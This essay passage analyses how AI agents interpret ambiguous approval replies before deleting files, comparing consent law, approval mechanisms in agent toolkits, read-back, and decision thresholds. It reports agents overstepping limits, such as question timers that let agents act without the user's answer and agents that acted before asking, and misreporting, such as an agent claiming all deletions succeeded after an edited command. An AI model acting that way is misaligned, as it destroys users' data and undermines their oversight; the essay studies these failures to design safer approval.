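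Lau and Kennedy argue that people are more likely to hide a bad experience than to invent one, so the higher figures should be more accurate. They also made the answers specific ("Yes, has happened to me") to discourage automatic agreement. Their argument is convincing for bankruptcy or addiction, but less so for the largest gap in their results, because whether a mechanic overcharged someone is partly a matter of opinion, and few people are ashamed to say so.

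Vague questions about character seem more sensitive to the format. In an earlier Pew experiment with 4,867 adults, 78% said that "honor and duty are my core values" described them well when they had to answer yes or no, but only 44% ticked it in a list. Few people want to say "no" to honor and duty, so the 78% probably includes some false agreement, though the 44% may also leave people out.

The water question doesn't settle the matter, because "yes" is the correct answer for everyone. It can show that people left out a true answer, but not that they agreed to a false one. A fair test would also need a drink that nobody has tried. When an agent asks "Delete file 3?", false agreement is the more dangerous error because it destroys a file.

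### Rules on how to ask

Some laws already regulate the form of such questions, though they cover personal data, not the files on a user's disk. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be specific, unambiguous and given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the articles but aren't binding on their own, add that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent.

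Under the GDPR's recitals, a company that wants to use data for several purposes needs consent for all of them. If people can't consent separately to different uses where separate consent would be appropriate, their consent is presumed not to be freely given. When a written form also covers other matters, the request for consent must stand out from them and use clear and plain language.

In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule about boxes to an online lottery that had pre-ticked its cookie box. The court noted that a user who leaves the box ticked may not have read the text next to it, or even noticed the box. Survey researchers have the same problem with empty boxes, because respondents may not have read those items either. By this standard, a user who types "keep: 2, 4" hasn't consented to the other four deletions just by not mentioning them.

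California's privacy regulations require businesses to use easily understood language and avoid double negatives when they ask for consent or take privacy requests. The regulations give an example of a confusing choice: "Yes" or "No" next to the statement "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information", where someone has to click "Yes" to stop the sale. An agent would create the same confusion by putting "Yes" and "No" buttons under "Don't delete file 3".

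## Approval designs that get a decision on every action

To act on "no, keep: 2, 4", an agent needs a decision about each of the six files. Some agents compare the reply with a list of accepted words, and some pass it to a language model. Others have the user choose an answer for each file on screen instead of typing.

### Sorting a typed reply into yes, no or edit

AgenticPal is an assistant that manages a user's Google calendar and task list. Before deleting anything, it lists the deletions and asks for "yes", "no" or "edit". According to its documentation, code compares the reply with fixed lists of words. "Yes", "y", "confirm", "ok" and "proceed" approve every deletion, while "no", "n", "cancel" and "abort" cancel them all.

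"No, keep: 2, 4" isn't on any of the lists, so AgenticPal deletes nothing and asks the user to reply "yes" to confirm or "no" to cancel. But the code hasn't stored the exception for 2 and 4, and the new question doesn't mention it. A user who assumes the exception still stands may type "yes", and AgenticPal will then delete all six items.

The new question also leaves out "edit", which is the option this user needs. In one of the documentation's examples, a user with three tasks types "edit" and then "Just delete the first task". AgenticPal replies with a new list containing only that deletion and asks again, so the user can catch a misunderstanding before losing anything. (The lists have no numbers and identify tasks by codes such as "task_123", so few users could tell which items they wanted to keep.)

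ABI-Core, a toolkit for building agents, asks the user to approve a whole plan. ABI-Core's *Plan Confirmation* describes fixed rules that sort the reply into an approval, a refusal, a request for changes or a description of those changes. The agent treats anything else as a new request. If the user replies "no, keep: 2, 4", the agent therefore cancels the plan if the word "no" is enough to count as a refusal, but starts making a new plan from those few words if the rules require an exact match.

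Asking for changes first works better. The agent adds the user's description of the changes to the original request, has a language model write a new plan, and shows it for approval. The model still has to interpret "keep: 2, 4", but the user sees that interpretation in the new plan before anything runs.

The new plan numbers its actions from 1 again, which can cause a different mistake. If the model drops deletions 2 and 4, the deletion of file 5 becomes number 3. A user still looking at the first list who types "keep 3 as well" would then save file 5 and lose file 3.

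ABI-Core also has a more serious gap. It needs a session to record that a plan is waiting for an answer, and in the documentation's sample code, an agent without a session runs the plan immediately. AgenticPal, by contrast, does nothing when it can't interpret a reply.

### Choosing from a list

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Its *elicitation* feature lets a tool send the user a form to fill in. The fields can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no answers, or one or more choices from a list. The reply also includes one of three actions: "accept" if the user submits the form, "decline" if they refuse, and "cancel" if they close it without choosing.

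The difference between "decline" and "cancel" is useful because pressing Escape isn't a refusal. The Model Context Protocol suggests offering alternatives after a "decline" and asking again later after a "cancel". But the response applies to the whole form. If a tool shows six files in one list and the user selects 2 and 4, the tool receives "accept" and two file names, but no decision on the other four. The tool could instead give each file its own field with the choices "delete", "leave in place" and "undecided".

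Forms can also have default values, and the standard says that programs that support defaults should pre-fill them. If the default is "delete", a user who submits the form without reading it approves six deletions. The pre-ticked box in *Planet49* has the same problem.

Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* explains how developers can use AskUserQuestion, Claude Code's question tool, in their own applications. The tool stores each answer under the text of its question, for example "Summary" under "How should I format the output?". It can ask up to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, so a list of six files has to be split across questions. Anthropic's sample code restarts the numbering at 1 for each question. If the first question lists files 1 to 4, files 5 and 6 become options 1 and 2 of the second.

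The sample code also lets users type an answer, and its two versions handle "no, keep: 2, 4" differently. Suppose the question is "Which files should I delete?" and the options are files 1 to 4.

| Version of the sample code | What it does with "no, keep: 2, 4" | Answer that Claude receives |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Splits the reply at the commas, finds that "no" isn't a number and falls back on the full text | "no, keep: 2, 4" |
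| TypeScript | Splits the reply at the commas and ignores the parts that don't start with a number | file 4 |

The TypeScript version discards "no" and "keep: 2" and records the 4 as a choice. Claude then receives what looks like a clear instruction to delete file 4, one of the two files the user wanted to keep. The Python version is safer only because it stops parsing sooner. Claude may still need permission for the deletion, and developers can write better code than the sample.

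### One decision for each action

Other toolkits hold back the actions themselves. To delete a file, an agent makes a *tool call*, a request to the surrounding software to run an operation. The software can pause each call until somebody approves it. To get six separate decisions, the agent has to make six calls. If it puts all six deletions into one command, the user gets only one approval prompt.

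LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has a component that pauses chosen tool calls for review. The reviewer can approve a call, edit it, reject it or respond to it. By default, the component collects all the paused calls in one list, and the application sends back a list of decisions in the same order. If the user wants to delete everything except files 2 and 4, the application sends:

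approve, reject, approve, reject, approve, approve

LangChain matches each decision to a file only by its position in the list. If the application shows the newest file first and sends the decisions in that order, LangChain applies them to the files in reverse, so it keeps files 3 and 5 and deletes files 2 and 4. The list of decisions and the list of files both have six entries, so comparing their lengths doesn't reveal the error. LangChain now recommends a newer mode that gives each paused call its own ID, and it plans to make that mode the default.

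The two modes also treat unanswered items differently. In the default mode, version 1.2.11 of LangChain's JavaScript code stops with an error if the number of decisions doesn't match the number of calls. In the newer mode, an unanswered call stays pending while the others go ahead, which suits a user who is still undecided about it.

If the user rejects even one call, the JavaScript code returns to the model without running the approved calls. With four approvals and two rejections, it deletes nothing. The model has to propose the four deletions again, and the user may have to approve them a second time. According to LangChain's main documentation, however, the component runs the approved calls and reports the rejected ones to the model.

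Developers also have to choose the right type of decision. "Respond" is for tools that ask the user a question, and LangChain passes the user's words to the model as a successful result. If an application sent "no, keep: 2, 4" as a response, the deletion would stop, but the model could continue as if the deletion had succeeded.

The Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the SDK pauses the run and returns a list of pending calls along with the run's saved state. The application can store that state if the user needs more time, then approve or reject the calls and resume the run from it. The SDK ties each decision to the ID of one call and pauses again if it reaches a call with no stored decision.

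A developer can also make a decision apply to all later calls to the same tool during the run. That saves time for harmless tools. For a deletion tool, it turns "yes" to file 1 into "yes" to any file the agent later decides to delete. (OpenAI's sample code approves every pending call in a loop without asking anyone, presumably to keep the example short. A developer who copied it would have an approval step that never refuses.)

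AG-UI, a standard for connecting agents to user interfaces, is stricter. The application's reply must cover every open request, and leaving one out is an error. For each request, the application sends the user's answer, which can be a refusal, or marks the request "cancelled" if the user gave no real answer. The agent treats a cancelled action as not executed.

This rule makes it impossible to overlook file 3, but it is awkward for a user who hasn't decided. Open requests block any new message that doesn't resolve them, so the user can't ask "What's in file 3?" unless the application first cancels the request or sends some answer to it. The agent would then have to propose the deletion again.

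| System | What it stores | If file 3 has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol form | One action for the whole form, plus the value of each field | The field is blank or has its default value |
| Claude Code's question tool | The chosen option or typed text for each question | The tool waits, unless the user has set a time limit |
| LangChain, default mode | A list of decisions in order | The JavaScript version stops with an error |
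| LangChain, newer mode | One decision for each call ID | The deletion stays pending |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | An approval or rejection for each call ID | The run pauses again |
| AG-UI | An answer or a cancellation for each request ID | The whole reply is an error |

In the last four rows, the software needs an explicit approval before it deletes file 3. In the first two rows, the result also depends on how the developer wrote the form or question and how the agent interprets the answer.

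### Questions that answer themselves

If an approval prompt has a time limit, the agent may treat silence as a decision. In mid-2026, Claude Code's question tool began continuing on its own if the user didn't answer within 60 seconds. nocode.tech, a trade blog, reported that the release notes didn't mention the change. It also reported that if a user answered part of a form and stepped away, the tool submitted those answers along with the model's guesses for the rest.

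In the six-file case, a user might mark files 2 and 4 as "leave in place" and then open file 3 to check what it contains. After a minute, the model would decide what happens to the other four files using the exception reading or some other guess, even though the user had given a clear answer only about files 2 and 4.

The timer didn't apply to Claude Code's permission prompts, so an agent that needed permission to delete a file still had to wait for it. But some people switch those prompts off and rely on the agent's questions. Thariq, the Claude Code developer who made the change, said the tool had been holding up long jobs and the timer should have been optional from the start. Thariq hadn't meant the tool to be a safety check but acknowledged that some users were treating it as one.

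Anthropic soon turned the timer off by default, but users can still turn it on. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) reports that a question that times out then takes whichever option is selected at that moment. If the dialog preselects the top option and that option is "Delete", the agent deletes the file when the user doesn't respond.

Other coding agents have had similar timers. A user complained on Cursor's forum that the agent skipped its own questions and carried on (*askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*). *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) explains that questions from OpenAI's Codex can have a time limit, after which the software may resolve them without the user's input.

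A time limit can instead cancel a risky action if nobody approves it in time, as in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example from a company that makes software for long-running processes. LangGraph, the system underneath LangChain's agents, waits indefinitely. Either behaviour is safe for the files. People who leave an agent working overnight can fairly complain about waiting, but the agent could do other work and leave the undecided files alone.

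A smaller problem is that the files may change during the wait. If the user approves deleting a draft on Monday and somebody adds three pages before the agent resumes on Friday, the approval was for an earlier version. LangChain advises developers to check external state again after a long pause, and AG-UI lets a request expire.

### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose an agent has found six files that look unused. The screen shows each file's number, name and a short description, and lets the user choose "delete", "leave in place" or "undecided", which is the default. The user wants to keep the lease and the contract, doesn't recognise the spreadsheet and is happy to lose the rest.

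| Number | File | User's choice | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old-notes.txt | delete | deletes it |
| 2 | lease.pdf | leave in place | nothing |
| 3 | budget-data.csv | undecided | nothing, and may ask again |
| 4 | contract.pdf | leave in place | nothing |
| 5 | installer.zip | delete | deletes it |
| 6 | screenshot.png | delete | deletes it |

The exchange then continues as follows:

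1. The screen sums up the choices: "Delete old-notes.txt, installer.zip and screenshot.png. Leave lease.pdf and contract.pdf in place. Undecided: budget-data.csv." The user confirms.
2. The software stores each choice with the file's number and full location, so the order of the list no longer matters.
3. Before each deletion, it checks that the record says "delete" and that the file hasn't changed since the user saw it.
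4. It tells the agent what happened to each file.
5. Later, the agent reports that budget-data.csv holds the figures for a report the user still has, and asks about it again. It is still number 3, although it is now the only file on the list.
6. The user chooses "leave in place", and the agent doesn't raise it again.

"Leave in place" avoids the double meaning of "keep" on Cursor's button. The "undecided" option lets the user finish the form without guessing about file 3. Because only "delete" leads to a deletion, if a row is skipped or an answer is lost, the file stays and the agent only has to ask again.

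Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Symposium, a project that gives coding agents separate workspaces, had a deletion tool that reported success as soon as the agent called it, before the user saw a confirmation box. If the user clicked "cancel", the workspace survived, but the agent treated it as deleted and would not continue working. The developers fixed this by delaying the tool's response until the user had decided.

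Claude Code's approval system can produce a similar mismatch. An application may change a command before approving it, for example by removing files 2 and 4 from a command to delete six files. Claude sees the result but isn't told about the change, so it may report that it deleted all six. By contrast, LangChain adds a note for the model by default when a reviewer edits a call.

The descriptions of the actions matter as much as the choices offered. In *The Decision Packet* (2026), Rajiv Pant, who builds tools for working with agents, describes a page for collecting such decisions. Pant's agent once produced a page with 15 decisions about a research project. The buttons worked, but the text was full of test codes and jargon that made sense only within the agent's session, and Pant made none of the decisions. Once the text was rewritten in plain language, Pant made all 15 in one sitting.

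### The "Take all remaining" trap

Pant's page shows one decision per row, with a recommendation, the evidence and the consequences of each choice. It marks the recommended option but never selects it in advance, and rows without an answer stay marked as undecided. For longer lists, a "Take all remaining" button accepts the recommendation in every undecided row. The page also has a filter that shows only some of the rows.

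The two don't work together as a user would expect. The filter changes which rows are visible, but the button still applies to all of them. Pant demonstrates this with an invented example of three rows:

| Row | Recommendation | Visible with "Routine only" | After "Take all remaining" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports service | Upgrade | yes | upgrade accepted |
| Payments service, during a freeze on changes | Upgrade | no | upgrade accepted |
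| Emergency switch for payments | Keep it and name an owner | no | recommendation accepted |

If a user filters for routine items, sees one harmless upgrade and clicks the button, they also approve an upgrade to the payments service during a freeze. The only warning is the count on the button, which is three remaining items when only one is visible.

The same thing could happen with the six files if the agent recommends deleting all of them and the user hides the documents to concentrate on the clutter. When the user clicks "Take all remaining", the software also deletes the hidden lease and contract. On the screen, "remaining" seems to mean the rows still visible, but the software applies it to every row without an answer. The reply "no, keep: 2, 4" leaves the same uncertainty about the remainder, but here the user resolves it by accident with a single click.

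Pant advises users to settle the exceptions first and then check the full set of remaining items. If the user has already marked files 2 and 4 as "leave in place", the button doesn't change them. A separate page for routine items is safer still. Both precautions depend on the user knowing that the button also covers rows that aren't visible. A button that covered only the visible rows would be better, because a user who misunderstood it would just leave some files undecided.

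The page also records which answers came from the button. This makes mistakes easier to find, though it doesn't prevent them. If the lease is missing a week later, the record shows that the user accepted its deletion in bulk rather than individually. Pant points out that the record can't measure attention, since someone can study every row before using the button or click a single option without understanding it.

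Another safeguard deals with proposals that change after the user answers. The software computes a fingerprint of the whole list, including the options and their stated consequences, and attaches it to the answers. If the agent later changes what "delete" would do to file 1, the fingerprints no longer match and the software rejects the old answers. The fingerprint doesn't cover the contents of a linked page or file, so Pant recommends saving the evidence too.

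### Reading the decision back

In a chat or on the phone, where there may be no form to fill in, the agent can restate the full decision before acting on it, which is called a *read-back*. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that people in conversation look for evidence that the other person has understood what they said. Users likewise need a way to check how the agent understood their preferences, preferably before it does something irreversible.

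Air traffic control requires read-back. When a controller tells a pilot to climb to a certain height or stop before a runway, the pilot repeats the instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes and corrects them. "Roger" isn't enough, because it shows only that the pilot heard something. Kim Cardosi's 1993 study of recordings from US control centres found communication errors in fewer than 1% of controllers' messages, and long messages led to errors more often than short ones.

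That rate doesn't show how much read-back contributes, since pilots and controllers also have training and a set vocabulary. Controllers also sometimes fail to notice a wrong repetition. A user who skims the agent's summary and types "yes" can miss an error in the same way.

An agent also can't simply copy the pilots. "Climb to nine thousand feet" has one meaning, so repeating the words is a good test of whether the pilot heard them. "No, keep: 2, 4" has several meanings, and an agent that answers "OK, keeping 2 and 4" has confirmed only that it received the text. A useful read-back replaces the user's words with the result for every file:

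"I'll delete old-notes.txt, budget-data.csv, installer.zip and screenshot.png. I'll leave lease.pdf and contract.pdf where they are. Shall I go ahead?"

If the user meant the selection reading, the mistake is now obvious. The file names also show whether the agent and the user were looking at different lists. A "yes" clearly covers the four deletions because they are in the question.

Designers of spoken dialogue systems call this *explicit confirmation*. The system asks whether it has understood and waits for an answer. With *implicit confirmation*, it mentions what it understood as it moves to the next step. A booking line might say "A train to Boston. What day would you like to travel?" This is quicker when the system is right, but when it's wrong, the caller has to interrupt and correct it while also thinking about the new question. In their 2005 work, Dan Bohus and Alexander Rudnicky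 found that users often don't correct a wrong implicit confirmation.

A caller searching for trains can correct the destination later. If an agent confirms the same way, by saying "Deleting the other four now. Is there another folder to clear?", the files may be gone by the time the user objects. Implicit confirmation is fine for the harmless part of the decision. An agent can say "I'm leaving the lease and the contract in place" and carry on, but it should wait for an answer before deleting the other files.

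In τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test of customer-service agents, a language model works for an online shop or an airline and talks to a simulated customer. Its rules require the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit "yes" before it changes the database, for example by cancelling or returning an order.

Under that rule, "no, keep: 2, 4" permits nothing, because it contains no "yes". The agent has to work out what the customer wants, list the resulting changes and ask again. However, τ-bench scores agents mainly on the final state of the database. An agent that made the right change without asking could still pass, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent asks first.

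Read-back works less well as the list gets longer. Six file names fit into a sentence or two, but nobody can check 60 by ear. In a chat, the agent could attach the full list and include the number of deletions in its question. On the phone, it would do better to send a link to a form or confirm a few files at a time.

### Do more prompts mean less attention?

Bobriakov (2026), in *LangGraph Interrupt Patterns Beyond the Basics*, warns that if an agent pauses before every action that affects an outside system, reviewers stop reading the requests within weeks. The log then shows a complete set of approvals that nobody really considered. In Claude Code's figures, users approve nearly everything and become less careful over a session, which suggests that this is a real danger for designs that require a decision on every action.

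An agent can get a decision on every action without interrupting the user for each one. Pant's page began with an agent checking websites for broken links. The agent asked 14 questions, one at a time, and stopped work after each. All 14 were reasonable, but Pant had to recall the context every time. On a single page, the user can compare the items in one sitting and still answer a separate question about each, as in the yes-or-no surveys.

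Asking fewer questions would also help. With LangChain, a developer can write a rule that determines whether each call needs review. An agent could then delete temporary files without asking and pause only for documents, so that prompts are rare enough to get the user's attention.

LangChain applies such a rule again when the agent resumes, and according to its documentation, the rule must give the same result both times. Suppose the rule requires review only for files that someone has opened in the past 30 days. The user rejects the deletion of the lease but takes a week to answer. By then, nobody has opened the lease for 31 days, so the rule no longer requires a review, and LangChain ignores the rejection and deletes the file. In the default mode, it instead stops with an error if the result has changed for only some of the calls.

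Someone also has to decide which items are routine, and the obvious signs can mislead. Another of Pant's invented examples is a clean-up of old settings in a company's software. One setting, an emergency switch for stopping payments, looks unused because it is normally off, and a rule based on age would treat it as safe to delete. The lease in the six-file folder could be misjudged in the same way, since people rarely open a lease until they need it.

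Undo protects against mistakes that get past both the rule and the user. If the agent moves files to a trash folder and empties it after 30 days, the user has time to recover a file deleted by mistake. The agent can then save its questions for actions it can't reverse. AgenticPal has no undo or trash folder, so users can't reverse an action once they approve it, though its developers plan to add both features.

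But undo works only if the user notices the mistake in time. A user who never looked at file 3 may not miss it until the report is due two months later. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email that people have already read, so the decision on a batch of six emails has to be right before the agent sends them.

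## What an agent should do with an ambiguous reply

In nearly every case so far, whoever interpreted the words wasn't the one who paid for a mistake.

| Wording | Did the context settle it? | Who pays for a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "No" to "Shall I implement it?" | Yes, the agent had asked one question about one plan | The user, who gets a change they refused |
| "No, keep: 2, 4" to "Shall I write six summaries?" | Mostly, because there are no summaries yet to save | The user, who gets the wrong summaries |
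| "Keep File" beside a deleted file | No, the user couldn't tell from the screen | The user, who loses the file |
| "Cancel my job", with no exact name | No | Whoever owns the job that the agent deletes |
| "Does not have A, B, and C" | The Supreme Court thought so, by six votes to three | Mark Pulsifer, who faces a 15-year minimum |
| "No, keep: 2, 4" to "Shall I delete these six files?" | No | The user, who loses up to four files |

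Context resolves an ambiguous reply when it rules out a reading, as the missing summaries do. The message about build mode in the March session doesn't rule out any reading, and an earlier request to clear out the folder only makes the exception reading more likely.

The justices had to pick a reading because a court can't ask Congress what it meant. An agent's developers can borrow the idea behind the rule of lenity and have the agent treat doubt as a reason not to delete. The agent can also ask the user what the reply meant.

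### Run only what every reading approves

A simple procedure follows from this:

1. List the live readings, meaning those that nothing in the conversation rules out, and note which actions each one approves.
2. Run the actions that all of them approve.
3. Settle the rest with one question that names the outcome for each item.
4. If the answer is still unclear, run nothing more and ask in a different form.

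If A(r) is the set of actions the user approves under reading r, the agent may run only the actions in the intersection of A(r) over all live readings. For the six files, the user approves deleting {1, 3, 5, 6} under the exception reading, {2, 4} under the selection reading, and nothing under the other two. No file appears in more than one set, so the agent can delete something only if a single reading is left. Here several are left, so it deletes nothing and asks, "Delete 1, 3, 5, 6 and leave 2, 4?"

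With other replies, the agent can act on part of the batch before asking. "Delete 1, 3, not 5, 6" could mean deleting files 1, 3 and 6 or only 1 and 3, depending on whether "not" also covers 6. Both readings include 1 and 3, so the agent can delete those immediately. It then needs to ask only about 6, which is ambiguous, and about 2 and 4, which the user didn't mention.

Running part of a batch is a bad idea when the actions depend on each other. Suppose an agent proposes to copy a folder to a new disk and then delete the original. If the user approved the deletion under every reading of the reply but the copy under only some, an agent that runs only the actions approved under every reading would delete the folder without copying it. The agent should treat linked actions as one item.

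The question in step 3 works best if it describes the most likely reading, because the user can then settle every item with a "yes". For six emails, the agent could ask "Send 2 and 4 and drop the other four?" A bare "no" would still be ambiguous, since the user may object to either half of the question, but it does no harm because nothing has run. The agent should then stop offering its own guesses. If the actions are file deletions, for example, it should ask "Which files should I delete, if any?" or show a form with a choice for each file. Asking which files to delete protects those the user isn't sure about, because the user will leave them off the list.

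How strict this procedure is depends on how likely a reading must be to count as live. An agent that treated every conceivable reading as live would never delete anything, because even a user who types "yes, delete all six" could have been answering the wrong message. Some readings are so unlikely that asking about them wastes the user's time.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that the user meant the exception reading. If the agent deletes the other four files without asking, the deletions are unauthorised with probability 1 − p, because none of the other three readings approves them. Let L be the average loss from one unauthorised deletion and c the cost of asking, both measured in the user's time. Acting has an expected cost of 4L(1 − p), and asking costs c. So the agent should act only if

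4L(1 − p) < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/(4L)

Suppose a lost file takes 10 minutes to replace and a question takes 15 seconds to answer. Four files take 2,400 seconds to replace, and 15/2,400 is about 0.6%, so deleting them without asking saves time on average only if p, the probability that the agent has read the reply correctly, is above 99.4%. If the agent instead moves the files to a recoverable bin and each takes 30 seconds to restore, four files take 120 seconds, and p only has to be above 87.5%.

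| Situation | Files at risk | Loss per file | Cost of asking | Act only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | 4 | 10 minutes | 15 seconds | 99.4% |
| Permanent deletion, user dislikes questions | 4 | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 97.5% |
| Permanent deletion, 2 of 60 files named | 58 | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 99.7% |
| Recoverable bin | 4 | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 87.5% |
| Recoverable bin, user dislikes questions | 4 | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 50% |

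For the top row, the agent would have to believe that fewer than one in 160 people who type "no, keep: 2, 4" mean anything other than the exception. None of the experiments on "no", negated lists or shortlists measured p for this reply, and readers in them rarely agreed that closely. A p of 99.4% seems far out of reach because there are good arguments for the refuse-all, open and selection readings, but the 87.5% needed for the recoverable bin is at least imaginable.

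The times are invented, and the formula rests on several assumptions:

- Losses add up, so losing four files is four times as bad as losing one. This fails if two of them are copies of the same thing.
- L is an average over all the files, including junk that nobody would miss. One irreplaceable file can dominate it. If one of the four would take five hours to recreate and the others nothing, L is 75 minutes and p has to exceed 99.9%.
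- The agent knows p. A language model that reports 99% confidence may be right much less often.
- The user answers the question correctly.

The last of these is doubtful, since people approve requests they haven't read. Let e be the chance that a user who doesn't want the deletions says "yes" to them anyway. The expected loss from asking is then c + 4L(1 − p)e, and the agent should act without asking if 4L(1 − p)(1 − e) < c. In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of testers failed to refuse a dangerous command. With e that high, the threshold for permanent deletion falls from 99.4% to 95.4%, which is still high. For the bin it falls to about 8%, because asking prevents few unwanted deletions when almost everyone says "yes". A user who has just typed an objection is probably paying more attention than those testers were, so the true thresholds should be closer to those in the table.

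That 8% also shows a flaw in the formula. Taken literally, it would have the agent delete files when the user almost certainly didn't approve, as long as the damage is easy to repair. The agent in the March session could have used the same justification, since a code change is usually easy to reverse. Being able to undo an action doesn't entitle the agent to override a refusal. The agent should use the formula only when it honestly thinks approval is the most likely meaning and needs to decide whether it is likely enough to act on. The 30 seconds it takes to restore a file also leaves out what the user thinks of an agent that deleted it after they said "no".

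Moving items to the bin instead of permanently deleting them is still the best way to limit the harm, because the agent can immediately reduce the loss from a misreading (L) but can't do much about its probability (p). If the agent does act, it should tell the user straight away what it moved and how to restore it.

### Three replies that come close

**"Yes, but keep 2, 4"** has only the exception reading, which is to delete every file except 2 and 4. A user who wanted to delete only those two would have typed "only 2 and 4" or just the numbers. The agent can delete the other four files without asking again. The user may not have looked closely at file 3, but they did approve its deletion, and an agent that questioned every clear approval would never finish.

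**"No, keep 2, 4, delete the rest"** also approves the four deletions. If the agent listed six files from a folder of forty, "the rest" could mean the other four on the list or the other 38 in the folder. Files 1, 3, 5 and 6 are in both sets, so the agent deletes them. It leaves the remaining 34 alone because it never proposed deleting them. It doesn't need to ask about them either, unless the user's original request covered the whole folder.

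Suppose that last week the user answered a similar question with "no, keep: 3" and, when asked, confirmed that the agent should delete the others. That is evidence that the user means "keep" as an exception to the deletions, but it is only one case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, puts the chance that a pattern continues after k cases out of k at (k + 1)/(k + 2), for someone who began with no idea either way. One confirmation gives 67%. It would take seven in a row to pass 87.5%, and 159 to reach about 99.4%. An agent that already thought the exception reading likely would need fewer confirmations, but it would still need many for permanent deletions.

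The user can prevent the ambiguity with one sentence, such as "when I write 'keep', delete everything else on the list". OpenAI's guidance also distinguishes explicit rules like this from habits. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) covers the rules on remembering users in the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under those rules, a model shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should also keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. So if the user began today's job with "check every deletion with me", the agent should still check, whatever it inferred from last week's shorthand.

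An agent that relies on a familiar pattern can also miss an important change. Cornelißen reports an example from the Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when the payee's bank details have changed. If last week's files were old downloads and today's are contracts, the user's reply may look the same, but a wrong guess would do far more harm.

### The case against asking

A question can take more time and effort than an estimate of 15 seconds suggests. The user has to stop what they are doing, remember what the files were and work out what the agent is asking. If they have left for the evening, the job may have to wait until morning. Some users don't want to be asked for confirmation at all.

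Anthropic appears to have built this concern into Claude Code. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes being frustrated for a week by Claude Code starting work that nobody had approved, then finding a paragraph in its built-in instructions that seemed to explain why. The paragraph tells the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task, so asking "Shall I…?" will block the work. It then instructs the model, "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The model should stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope that the user has to decide.

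Milco searched the program file and found the text. Claude Code seems to add it only under some settings, but Milco couldn't work out which. It was active on a personal machine in manual mode, with the user at the keyboard, while the agent on a work account said it didn't have the text.

The instruction makes sense for someone who leaves an agent running overnight. Most of an agent's decisions are small and easy to reverse, and a user who returns in the morning to a question about a variable name has lost a night's work. The instruction also stops the agent from permanently deleting the six files, which is destructive. Moving them to a bin is reversible, though, so the agent could take the instruction as permission to go ahead. But the agent doesn't know whether the move still "follows from the original request" after the user has said "no".

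The premise of the paragraph is also weakest when there is a reply to interpret, because someone who typed "no, keep: 2, 4" ten seconds ago is at the keyboard and can answer another question. If the user has already left, for example by replying by email and then boarding a plane, the agent can leave the files alone and put the question in its final report. Six unneeded files then take up space for another day, which does almost no harm.

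Waiting does more harm when the actions have a deadline. If the six items are replies that customers expect tonight, holding them all back may let down six people. But a reply sent by mistake can't be unsent, while a late one usually needs only an apology. An agent that expects its user to leave should resolve the ambiguity early, while the user can still answer.

Milco's own remedy, an instruction to the agent, goes too far in the other direction. It cancels Anthropic's paragraph, tells the agent that the user is watching, and requires it to refer every technical decision "with more than one defensible resolution" to the user. Nearly every line of code fits that description, and a user who got a question about each would soon stop reading them. But Milco is right that being able to reverse an action doesn't give the agent permission to take it.

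In the table above, quadrupling the penalty for annoying the user with a question lowered the threshold for moving files to the bin without asking from 87.5% to 50%, but lowered the threshold for permanent deletion only from 99.4% to 97.5%. Annoyance is therefore a good reason to ask less about things the user can easily restore, but a poor reason to skip the question before a permanent deletion. It is also a reason to cover all six files in one question.

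A question protects the files only if the agent asks it before deleting them and acts on the answer. Many agents in AuthorizationBench asked only after they had overstepped, so asking more questions does not necessarily make an agent safe.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives models different advice for answering questions and for taking actions. A model that answers an unclear question can make a safe guess and state its assumptions. An agent that acts on unclear goals should minimize the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not", the model should lean towards asking before any potentially harmful action. "No keep 2, 4", typed in a hurry without punctuation, would be a good example of such a mistake.

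If doubt remains, OpenAI allowed reasonable assumptions, provided that the result is acceptable "across plausible scenarios" and the agent avoids significant risks that nobody approved. This is slightly looser than running only the actions that the user approved under every plausible reading of the reply, because an action can be acceptable even under a reading in which the user didn't approve it. For example, moving an obvious duplicate to a bin might pass OpenAI's test and fail the stricter one.

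One of the document's examples shows how an agent can limit the harm from a misreading before an ambiguous reply arrives. A user asks an agent to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete promotional emails from the past six months. The document says the agent should list the newsletters before unsubscribing and suggest archiving the emails, rather than start deleting in bulk. The agent should check first even though this instruction is much clearer than "no, keep: 2, 4".

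The same document also warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. It therefore recommends agreeing in advance on what the agent may do and when it has to stop. For the six files, the user could say at the start that the agent may delete installers and screenshots but must ask about documents, so that the reply would affect fewer files.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more weight to what the user wants. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation and wants the model to understand what people want rather than follow instructions word for word. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

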